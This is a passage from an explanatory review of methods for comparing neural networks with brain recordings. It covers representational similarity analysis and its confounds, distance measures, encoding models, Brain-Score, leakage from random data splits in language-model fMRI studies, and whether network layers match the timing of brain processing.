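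The simulations don't establish that ordinary networks get high scores this way, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found such a confound in existing datasets. The brain recordings also came from earlier experiments with unmarked pictures, so the animals and people had no pixel to respond to. A simple test of behaviour also identifies the pixel networks, because they fail when the pixel is removed. But the simulations do rule out the assumption that a system with a different process would rarely get a high score. Nobody knows how often such a system would get one with a typical set of photographs.

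Some philosophers hold that a representation's content consists in its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with matching distances between their representations represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the distances still vary with the choice of pictures. The definition also leaves out what psychologists usually want to know, such as whether the system recognises objects by their shape or by how light reflects from them.

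### The answer depends on the measure

Even with the pictures fixed, the researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between responses. Suppose three units respond to one picture with activations of 1, 2 and 3, to a second with 2, 4 and 6, and to a third with 3, 2 and 1. The correlation distance between the first and second responses is zero, and between the first and third it is as large as possible. By Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the third response is closer to the first (2.8) than the second is (3.7).

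Such choices can change which of two real networks appears more brain-like. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* compared fMRI data with two image networks, AlexNet (2012) and CLIP, a newer and much larger model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP generally scored lower than AlexNet with correlation distance but slightly higher with Euclidean distance.

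Results differ more between RSA and other methods. Ansh Soni and colleagues concluded, in a preprint first posted in 2024 and revised in July 2026, that findings about the similarity of networks and brains depend strongly on the measure. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, cite that work as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) found the same when comparing recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, with recordings from monkeys. The measures gave different results for which networks were closest to the recordings, and even for whether the networks were closer to the recordings than altered copies of those recordings were.

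Agreement between measures is not always independent support, either. Researchers often report centred kernel alignment (CKA) alongside RSA as a second check, but The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that CKA is mathematically equivalent to a version of RSA that first subtracts the average response.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used a measure that ignores everything irrelevant to a particular task. For a pair of categories such as cars and boats, they found the direction in each system's responses that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction indicates how car-like or boat-like it is for that system. They then correlated these positions across images. The average correlation was 0.57 between two macaques and 0.29 between the macaques and 43 image networks. This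 gap is large, although 0.57 is a rough benchmark because it comes from only two animals. Networks that were better at labelling photographs tended to have lower correlations with the macaques, whereas earlier work with other measures had found that more accurate networks were more brain-like.

A measure can also fail to separate models that differ. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched short video clips. In most visual regions, several models had average scores within the statistical uncertainty of the best model's score, despite large differences in structure, training data and goal. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, had already reported a similar result for nine networks and 62 pictures.

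Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement. Each region of the visual brain is more similar to some regions than to others, and this profile of similarities is very stable from person to person. A model layer that really resembled a region should have the same profile. Many of the top-ranked models failed this test, and models with equivalent ordinary similarity scores differed widely on it.

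### Does RSA pick out a mechanism?

The philosopher Grujičić draws a stronger conclusion from the variety of measures, arguing that a high score under one measure is compatible with several mechanisms. Some philosophers and neuroscientists use RSA scores as an important part of their evidence that image networks explain object recognition by describing the mechanism behind it, meaning the organised parts and activities that together produce it. Grujičić argues that correlation and Euclidean distance pick out different kinds of mechanism, because they depend on different features of the responses. For example, only Euclidean distance distinguishes a strong version of a pattern from a weak one. To choose between the measures, a researcher would need to know which features the brain uses to recognise objects, which is what the comparison was meant to reveal.

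*Measures of Neural Similarity* partly answers Grujičić's objection by testing the distances against each other instead of assuming that correlation is the right one. If two stimuli evoke similar brain states, a classifier that reads the brain data should confuse them more often, as it might confuse a sparrow with a robin but not with a moped. The best distance is the one that predicts these confusions most accurately. The distances ranked the same across brain regions within a study, but Dujmović and colleagues note that the ranking differed between studies. The brain may also read its own signals differently from the classifier. The objection is weaker if the choice of measure has independent support, but few published scores have such support.

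There is also experimental evidence that a score can miss differences in mechanism. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a training objective to change how the units were organised into groups with similar responses. RSA and CKA scores did not change significantly, but the altered networks differed from the others in how their units were connected and in which parts of the input influenced their answers. This tests the scores more directly than a comparison with a brain does, because the experimenters knew how the networks differed internally.

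### Easy features can dominate the score

RSA gives more weight to a feature that changes the responses a lot than to one that changes them a little. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead. It describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, an easy one (a weighted sum of the inputs) and a hard one (a complicated combination of them). The network learned to output both without error on new examples, but in its last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%.

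Suppose, as a simplification, that the distance between a network's responses to two inputs increases by 10 if the inputs differ in the easy property and by 1 if they differ in the hard one. Over a large, balanced set of inputs, this network's similarity score would be 0.995 with a network that computes only the easy property, and 0.10 with one that computes only the hard property. The first score is nearly perfect, even though one of the two networks being compared cannot compute the hard property at all.

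The real comparisons gave the same result. The network that computed both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of learning, because networks learn easy features first and those features continue to account for a larger share of the activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

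The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature well in several ways. For example, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can divide up the possible inputs in different ways, which produce different distances. A low score can therefore reflect a real difference in process between two networks that compute the same thing.

In biology, the same bias towards easy features could undermine the usual standard for a good score. Because brain recordings are noisy and people differ, researchers commonly judge a model against the similarity between one person's brain and another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) makes this comparison the central requirement for a brain-like model. But if two people share the easy features and handle the hard ones in incompatible ways, a model with only the easy features can match the similarity between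 them and still lack much of what each person computes. Whether brains have this bias is an open question.

### Eight classes are enough

A result from May 2026 makes it more important to understand what high scores show. Neuroscientists usually train their models of vision to sort ImageNet's million-plus photographs into 1,000 categories, or on the even finer task of telling individual photographs apart. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, instead trained networks to distinguish only 2 to 64 very broad classes.

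They made the classes by passing the photographs through a trained network, such as CLIP, and finding the direction along which its responses varied most. Splitting the photographs in half along this direction gave two classes, splitting them along the next direction as well gave four, and a third split gave eight. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels, keeping everything else the same as for a comparison network with 1,000 classes.

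The networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the comparison network's RSA score, both for fMRI data from eight people and for recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. To measure agreement with human behaviour, Mehta and Bonner used 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures, drawn from 1,854 kinds of object. A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP agreed with these judgments better than any other model they tested, including CLIP itself. Networks trained on coarse labels for 1% of the photographs beat the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

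Since the labels came from trained networks, the new networks could have picked up some of CLIP's knowledge. Mehta and Bonner checked this by making eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes did slightly worse than those trained on the CLIP classes, but they still matched the 1,000-class network on human fMRI and beat it on the judgments. But networks trained on coarse classes made from raw pixel values scored lower on the brain data than an untrained network.

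Mehta and Bonner conclude that a simple goal may be enough to produce human-like visual representations. A less generous reading is that the score depends mainly on whether a system separates broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. Both could be true, because people also separate these groups strongly, but the second reading makes a high score weaker evidence that a network represents objects as people do. If there were ten groups of equal size, about 90% of all pairs of objects would come from different groups. A network could then score well by keeping the groups apart, even if it arranged the animals within their group very differently from how people do.

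One of their analyses addresses this worry but doesn't resolve it. The eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the individual objects and, on average, in every group. However, each object's score uses its distances to all the other objects, so the score for a gorilla, for example, also benefits from a clear separation between animals and everything else. A score computed only from pairs of animals would be more informative. People can also tell hundreds of kinds of animal apart, and Mehta and Bonner accept that eight classes can't provide this ability.

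The result also counts against the idea that harder tasks make networks more like brains. The eight-class task is far easier, judged by its number of labels, but it led to equal or higher scores. A high RSA score is therefore poor evidence that a network had to solve a hard, human-like problem. The result doesn't refute the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which define difficulty by the number of units a task requires and concern a much stricter kind of similarity than RSA measures.

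### How RSA can test a claim

Dujmović and colleagues say their results do not discredit RSA itself, and much of the criticism concerns how researchers use it. Developers of the method have fixed several of its statistical faults. For example, noise makes two recordings of the same brain state look different, which inflates every distance. Researchers can remove this bias by combining differences from separate runs of the experiment, because the noise is independent between runs and averages out to zero. They can also resample both the people and the pictures to check that a difference between two models would hold for new people and pictures. These methods keep researchers from drawing conclusions from chance patterns. They do not help with confounds, because a new sample of animals on grass has the same confound as the old one.

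*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* calls for experiments that remove confounds by altering the images, as the second set of four pictures does. Researchers can also write down the dissimilarity matrix that each hypothesis predicts and see which one fits the data best. RSA then compares explicit explanations, and the main evidence is no longer a match with a complex network whose features nobody knows.

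The two ways of multiplying predict different patterns of similarity. A system that rounds to the nearest ten turns both 46 × 36 and 54 × 36 into 50 × 36, with a correction of 144, so its internal states for these two problems should be similar at some stage. It turns 44 × 36 into 40 × 36 instead. A system that uses partial products should have more similar states for 46 × 36 and 44 × 36, which share the products 1,200 and 240. A system that only tracks the size of the answer would show the same pattern, because these two answers are also closer together. If the states for 46 × 36 were more similar to those for 54 × 36 than to those for 44 × 36, that would be good evidence for rounding, because neither alternative predicts it.

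RSA can also provide evidence against a model. If a network and a brain region had the same similarity structure, they should score near the limit set by noise on any set of pictures. A reliable low score on even one set therefore refutes the claim that they share that structure. It doesn't refute the claim that they compute the same function, as the networks with hard tasks show.

### What a report of a score needs

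A similarity score is evidence for a claim about process only if the report names the claimed process and at least one rival, and gives the score expected from each. For systems A and B, a score of 1 on the first set of pictures is no evidence that both detect animals, because a grass detector would also score 1. Readers can see this only if the report says how the main features of the pictures vary together. The simplest way to show this is to include the scores of matrices built from the obvious alternatives, such as colour, background and broad category, and to repeat the analysis within categories.

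The report should also say which distance the researchers used, why it suits the claim, and whether the result holds under a measure that ignores different properties of the representations. For comparison, it should include the similarity score between two people's brains and the score of an untrained network of the same design, since some measures give larger networks higher scores by chance. Without these two scores, readers can't tell whether a score of, for example, 0.3 is high or low.

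The score also depends on how the layer is chosen. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* describes using the best-matching layer as standard. A model with dozens of layers then has dozens of chances to score well. Mehta and Bonner avoided this problem by using one set of pictures to choose the layer and another to score it.

Finally, because a process has more than one step, researchers who make a claim about process should predict the geometry at several successive stages. They should include pictures for which a rival process would produce a different geometry at one of those stages. They also need evidence that the system uses the states they are comparing, which a dissimilarity matrix cannot provide.

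## What does success at predicting brain activity show?

Unlike RSA, an encoding model is fitted to the brain data to predict brain responses from a network's activity. If its predictions are good, the network's activity must carry information that varies with the brain's responses to the stimuli tested. That information could be the meaning of a sentence or just the number of words in it.

### From activations to a predicted scan

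To build an encoding model for language, researchers record a person's brain activity during a text and run the same text through a network. They then look for weights that turn the activations of one layer, $x_1$ to $x_k$, into the response of one voxel, which is one of the small cubes that make up an fMRI image:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Every voxel or electrode gets its own weights, and there are often more weights than data. A layer of GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,600 units, while one much-used fMRI experiment has responses to only 384 sentences. Ordinary regression could fit those responses perfectly, noise included. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

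$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. Researchers set the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values on part of the training data.

Researchers calculate the score on data they didn't use to fit the weights. For example, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) used brain scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. It fitted the weights on nine stories and predicted the responses to another. Because blood flow lags behind nerve activity, the regression received four copies of the network's activity, delayed by about two to eight seconds. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Other studies use $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing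 the average response.

Even a perfect model can't predict the noise in brain recordings, so its score has an upper limit, called the noise ceiling. Chen and Bonner (2024) explain in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* that researchers usually estimate this ceiling from how well responses agree across repeated trials or across people. Suppose two recordings of the same responses correlate at 0.64. If their noise is independent, a perfect model would correlate at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with either of them. A model that correlates at 0.4 reaches half the ceiling but explains only a quarter of the variance that a perfect model would.

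This method of predicting brain activity doesn't require a neural network. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the method, treats any set of features as a hypothesis about what a part of the brain represents. The features might be the amount of motion in each part of a video, or the kinds of object in it. The features in a network's layer are also such a hypothesis, but nobody knows exactly what information they contain.

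### What Brain-Score ranks

Brain-Score, the best-known ranking of such predictions, began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. According to MIT Quest's *brain score* page, researchers upload models of vision or language, and the platform compares them with brain recordings and human choices from dozens of experiments. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes the vision results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each neural, behavioural or engineering benchmark.

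Brain-Score's code page gives an example model with a raw score of 0.225 on recordings from macaque IT, a late visual area, where the ceiling is 0.816. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling and squaring the result gives a final score of 0.076. This means the model explains about 8% of the variance in the recordings that any model could explain.

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) justified the ranking by assuming that the networks most similar to the brain in function will also be the most similar in mechanism. This is close to the premise that Guest and Martin reject. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) made a better argument when they proposed combining results from many laboratories, so that a single model has to explain a whole domain such as vision. A model is less likely to pass many tests by accident than one, provided the tests don't share a confound.

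During the 2010s, networks that labelled photographs more accurately also tended to predict activity in the primate visual system better. Linsley, Feng and Serre report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that this trend has levelled off on three benchmarks, and in some cases reversed, as networks reach or exceed human accuracy.

The most influential result for language came from Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings in 2021. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best and, in one dataset, explained 100% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained models with random weights did well, so the transformer's design itself seemed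 somewhat brain-like.

### How neighbouring sentences leak

The 2021 study assigned samples to the training and test sets at random. In its main fMRI dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with a new sentence every eight seconds. Responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as how alert the reader is at that moment. If the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set, a regression whose inputs identify the passage can predict the response to the third from the responses to its neighbours.

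Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model with no access to the words. Its features encode only which passage a sentence comes from and roughly where it falls in that passage, so nearby sentences have similar values. When sentences were split randomly between training and test data, this model predicted the fMRI responses better than GPT-2 XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other. To see how these percentages are calculated, suppose a network explains 3% of the variance, a simpler model explains 2.5%, and the two together explain 3.2%. The network adds only 0.7 points to the simpler model, so the other 2.3 of its 3 points, or 77%, are shared with the simpler model.

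When the researchers held out whole passages, the wordless model scored zero because it has no way to relate a new passage to an old one. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The layers that best predicted brain activity also changed, from the early and late layers with random splits to the middle layers with whole passages held out.

A later and larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), found that the main comparisons from 2021 did not hold under a different data split. Skill at next-word prediction correlated with better prediction of brain activity only if the comparison included static word embeddings, which give each word the same set of numbers whatever its context. Among models that do use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets.

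GPT-style models, which read from left to right, also lost their advantage over models that read in both directions. Part of that advantage came from summarising each sentence by the network's activity at its last token, which was always a full stop. With this method, 51% of the pairwise comparisons significantly favoured the left-to-right models, compared with fewer than 10% when the activity was averaged or summed over all the words.

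The problem is limited to a particular line of work. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found random splits in only one. Samuel Nastase, who works on such models, reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He called the criticism correct but worried that readers would dismiss sound research along with the flawed work. He listed many studies that held out continuous stretches of text or whole stories, and noted that the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction has appeared in larger samples, including fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95. Hadidi and colleagues referred to "illusions of alignment" in the preprint's title, but in the 2026 version they write that spurious alignment "can emerge" and that their findings are not a blanket critique of the field.

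### Sentence length, position and single words

Very simple features predict these recordings well, even with whole passages held out. Feghhi and colleagues started with the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, then added more complex features step by step. The table gives the percentage of variance explained in the two fMRI experiments.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
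|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| Adding static word embeddings | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| Adding word senses and sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| Adding GPT-2 XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

All the numbers are small because the response to a single sentence is mostly noise. Length, position and a list of word meanings together predicted brain activity about four-fifths as well as GPT-2 XL in the first experiment, and better than GPT-2 XL in the second.

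For the untrained GPT-2 XL, sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the score in one experiment and all of it in the other. A network with random weights can carry this information for two reasons, neither of which suggests a brain-like design. First, one of its early operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average more than zero, so the sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. Second, the network adds a fixed pattern to each input according to its place in the text, which makes sentences at the same position look alike.

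Hadidi and colleagues found much the same in the other two datasets, one of people reading single sentences with electrodes on the brain and one of people listening to stories. Position and word rate (the number of words per scan) accounted for over 80% of GPT-2 XL's score on the electrode data and nearly all of its score on the story data, though that score was close to zero. Three other trained models gave similar results.

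The brain responses may still reflect meaning despite this overlap. In the electrode recordings, activity rises over the course of a sentence, apparently because the reader is building up its meaning, and simply numbering the words from one to eight will predict that rise. Static word embeddings also carry information about meaning, so a match based on them still reflects something about language. But a system that only looks up each word separately can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and on these data it predicts brain activity almost as well as one that can. Hadidi and colleagues add that small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage, because models with more features overfit more easily.

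### Backgrounds and flexible mappings

Confounds also raise scores in vision. In one of Brain-Score's datasets, macaques saw objects in random poses on random backgrounds, which should make the background irrelevant. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) fitted the usual regression and tested it on 168 pairs of images. The network received either the same image as the monkey or the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background. For the four networks tested, changing the background cut the prediction of IT responses by more than half.

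The score therefore depends heavily on the background, even though Brain-Score uses it to measure how well networks model object recognition. This doesn't show whether the networks differ from IT, because if IT neurons also respond to backgrounds, a perfect copy of IT would also score lower when shown a different background from the one the monkey saw.

A linear mapping can also hide differences between systems. Suppose a layer responds strongly to grass and weakly to animals, while a brain region does the opposite. RSA would give the pair a low score, but a regression can still predict the region well by putting a large weight on the animal signal and a small one on the grass signal. A layer with thousands of features provides many such signals, which may partly explain why large networks score well.

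Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether flexible fitting can still identify the right model. They fitted linear mappings from 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgments, so they knew the true source. The model that fitted the artificial data best was not always the one that had produced them. Identifying the right model is harder with real data, since none of the candidates is likely to be the true source.

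### Is the match specific to language?

Sentence length can't explain all of the models' success at predicting brain activity. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared models trained on text with three transformers trained on proteins, which learned to fill in missing parts of a sequence, as some of the text models did. At predicting six people's fMRI responses to 243 sentences, the protein models scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23 and the best 0.65. These scores are fractions of a noise ceiling of 0.32, so the best one corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21.

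The result held when Parra compressed the brain data from about 200,000 dimensions to 50. For the best model, two measures that compare distances without fitting a regression also showed a match. One of them, CKA, was largely predictable from the regression scores, so it adds less evidence than an independent check would.

The protein comparison controls well for the network's design and type of training, and it rules out the idea that any trained transformer would score well. It can't show which information about language matters for the text models' scores, because static word embeddings also come from text and would probably pass the same test. The sentences also come from the dataset that caused the trouble described above, and Parra doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage always stayed on the same side of the split.

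Removing information about word order lowered the scores by up to 0.4. This could mean that the match with brain activity depends on sentence structure, or that the models, which had learned to use that information, produced poor representations of everything without it.

Other studies strengthen the case for language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models with fMRI recordings in three languages. How well a model matched the brain depended on which languages it had learned from, which word rate alone would not predict. Earlier work had found that models predicted both halves of the brain about equally well, although language depends mostly on the left. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* found that models come to predict the left half better as they acquire formal linguistic competence, roughly a command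 of grammar.

There is also evidence that context matters. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* used language models to turn captions of photographs into numbers, and compared them with the brain activity of people looking at the photographs. In every region of the visual cortex tested, the numbers for whole captions matched brain activity significantly better than averages of the numbers for their separate words, a difference that a lookup table for words would not show.

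These results support the claim that trained models and brains share information about language, including some that depends on context. They are weaker evidence that models and brains process that information in the same steps. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that language models may fit brain data because learning to predict words teaches them generally useful features of language. If so, the match would not show that the brain also works by predicting words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion after holding out whole scanner runs.

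A model does not need to match brain activity closely to predict words well. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes versions of BERT, an older language model, that were trained to be worse at predicting brain activity. Their predictions were significantly worse for six participants, but there was no significant difference in language modelling.

### Does the model match only the right region?

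V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has a lot in common with its neighbour V2 and less with areas that respond to complex motion. The stricter test by Höfling and colleagues checks whether a network layer matched to V1 shares this pattern of similarities.

They first measured how similar V1 in one person is to each of the regions in another person, which gives a list of scores. They then scored a network layer against the same regions and correlated the two lists. In this invented example, two models match V1 equally well.

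| Region in the second person | V1 of the first person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| MST (motion) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with V1's list | | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The models would tie in a ranking based on V1 alone. But B matches every region about equally well, so its V1 score is little evidence that it resembles V1 in particular.

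In the real comparison, the V-JEPA 2 models, which Meta trained on large numbers of videos, had the highest overall scores among the 47 networks, both with RSA and with encoding models. With encoding models, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all regions. That standard is easier to meet because the other person's recordings are noisy, while a network's activations are not. Averaging the recordings of the other nine people removes much of the noise and gives a substantially higher standard.

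On the new test, all the networks scored below the level of agreement between people. The V-JEPA models did badly for most regions, and requiring a good result on both tests excluded them from most lists of best candidates. Höfling and colleagues based this main comparison on RSA scores, but V-JEPA also predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well in their encoding models.

The test depends on the regional patterns being real features of the brain. The patterns for six regions were stable from person to person and resembled the nerve-fibre connections in scans of 1,065 other people. A network could still pass if it had the right mixture of information at each stage but computed it differently from the brain. Failing is more informative than passing, because it counts against the claim that a particular layer does the job of a particular region.

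### Predicting and explaining

Höfling and colleagues distinguish a network that is a useful tool from one that models how the brain computes. Prediction may be enough for a digital twin, a simulated brain area on which researchers can try out experiments. An explanation has to identify which features the brain uses and how it gets from one stage of processing to the next. A single prediction score can't show this. *Back to the Feature* proposes examining which dimensions of a language model's activity produce the match to brain activity.

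A network can predict brain activity well while processing information very differently from the brain. One example is a network for mouse vision. Its developers fitted it directly to recordings from mice watching natural videos, and it is among the best predictors of such recordings. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, tested how its units responded to moving stripes and dots, as a physiologist would test neurons. In the early layers, they found whole groups of units that responded strongly to everything, which has no counterpart in the mouse's retina. The middle stage, where activity feeds back into itself, came closest to the visual cortex. The last stage got its accuracy by combining many specialised response patterns, each much more uniform than any real type of cell.

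Bertram and colleagues therefore call the network only a "partial digital twin". A laboratory could still use it to choose promising stimuli before an experiment on live mice. Researchers who want to find out how a mouse gets from an image on the retina to a response in the cortex would need a network whose early stages also behave like the mouse's. Bertram and colleagues suggest adding feedback to those stages as a first step.

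## Do networks and brains process information in the same order?

Networks and brains both process information in stages, so researchers can ask whether the stages correspond. If they correspond in time, a network's earlier layers should best match brain activity soon after a word or picture appears, and its later layers should best match later activity. If they correspond in place, earlier layers should match brain regions close to the input from the eyes or ears, and later layers should match regions further along the processing pathway.

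Even a perfect correlation between the two orders would not show that the network and the brain perform the same sequence of operations. Both methods of multiplying 47 by 36 start with the digits and end with 1,692. Their first states would match best, and so would their last states, even though one method goes through 1,200 and the other through 1,800.

Almost any system that turns pixels into object names will represent edges before objects, so models with a different process would usually match the brain's order too. This is a bigger concern than luck, since four layers would line up with four brain areas in the right order by chance only once in 24 times.

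### A podcast and 48 layers

The best-known evidence that networks and brains process information in the same order over time comes from Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven had electrodes in the four language regions the team studied.

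The team ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each layer, they compressed the activity for each word to 50 numbers. They then fitted encoding models to predict the signal at each electrode, with a separate model for each of 161 time points from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. They found the time at which each layer best predicted a region's activity and correlated these times with the layer numbers.

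The main analysis used only the 1,709 words (36% of the total) that were GPT-2 XL's top prediction. The correlation was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. The team then repeated the analysis with 1,808 words that were not among the model's top five predictions.

| Region | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
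| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The middle superior temporal gyrus, which is near the early auditory cortex, showed no significant relation for either set of words. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that this region responds to speech sounds rather than to whole words. They also write that their results held for both predicted and unpredicted words, but they held in only two of the four regions. The analysis of predicted words gave similar results with Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers.

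The team shuffled the layer numbers 100,000 times and almost never got a correlation as high as 0.85. This test overstates the certainty of the result because the 48 layers are not independent observations. Each layer makes a limited change to the previous layer's output, so the best times will tend to drift gradually, and any steady drift produces a strong correlation. A statistical model that let the effect of depth vary between electrodes and patients was a more useful check, and the effect was still significant.

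### From one word to the next

The order could also arise without any shared operations. Listeners don't know a word before they hear it, so for each word, Goldstein and colleagues used the model's activity from when it had read only the preceding words. At that point, the early layers mostly carry information about the previous word, and the last layers carry the model's prediction of the next one.

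When a listener hears "salt and pepper", their brain is still processing "and" as "pepper" begins, and a few hundred milliseconds later it is mostly processing "pepper". A model that has just read "and" mostly represents "and" in its early layers and "pepper", the next word, in its later ones. Suppose the share of activity devoted to "pepper" rises from 10% to 90% in both, over time in the brain and across layers in the model. A layer with a share of 30% will then best match the brain when its share is also 30%. The order of the layers will therefore match the order of the brain activity exactly, even if the two systems process the words in very different ways.

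Brain activity does overlap between words in this way. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same podcast recordings along with ten hours of MEG. Information about the previous word improved predictions of brain activity even after the current word had begun, but information about the next word helped only once people had heard that next word. In the temporal pole, Goldstein and colleagues found that the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, as one would expect if that layer mostly carries the previous word. Goldstein and colleagues accept that such early matches could reflect either leftover context or prediction of the coming word.

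Recent work makes the second possibility less convincing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that neighbouring words share enough information to make the brain appear to represent a word before the listener hears it. Azizpour and colleagues found that most of this early signal remained after they removed the influence of the eight preceding words, but that it mostly differed from the pattern the word itself later produced.

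To test a simple version of the drift explanation, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the first and last real layers in varying proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the artificial ones. This rules out a straight-line drift from one word to the next, but not an uneven drift in which, for example, the layers determine the grammatical class of the next word before its topic. In another control, they removed from each layer whatever it shared with the layer that predicted brain activity best. The order remained, so the early and late layers contain information they don't share with that layer, but this information could still be about the previous and next words.

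Words the network failed to predict are a harder test, because its last layers are then moving toward the wrong word. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the correlation for these words is 0.81, which counts against the drift explanation there. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, the correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.09, as that explanation predicts. Even the inferior frontal result isn't decisive, since a wrong guess often has the same grammatical class or topic as the right word.

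A more direct control would repeat the timing analysis after removing from every layer whatever static embeddings of the previous and current words can predict. If the order remained, a drift between the meanings of the two words could not explain it. Goldstein and colleagues do not report this control.

### Which models show the order?

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 22 models, using MEG recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They tested nine layers of each model. When they averaged the times for nine of the models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99. Averaging removes much of the scatter, and the correlation for GPT-2 XL alone was 0.85. The order also appeared in two recurrent models, but not in untrained models.

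The correlation depended on model size and context length. In a family of models that differed only in size, it rose from a non-significant 0.44 for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest. For another model, it rose from 0.19 when the model received one word at a time to 0.93 with a context of 1,000 words.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that models and brains share a computational path. But the drift explanation predicts similar results, because larger models with more context predict the next word better and so should move closer to that word. It also fits the results for BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. These models matched brain activity about as well as the others but showed no significant order. Raugel and colleagues instead point out that left-to-right models are closer to how people take in speech.

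They also compared words by how predictable they were. The correlation was 0.92 for the most expected quarter of words and 0.83 for the most surprising quarter, and the timing did not differ significantly between the two groups. The order therefore doesn't depend on correct guesses, although the point about partly correct guesses applies here too.

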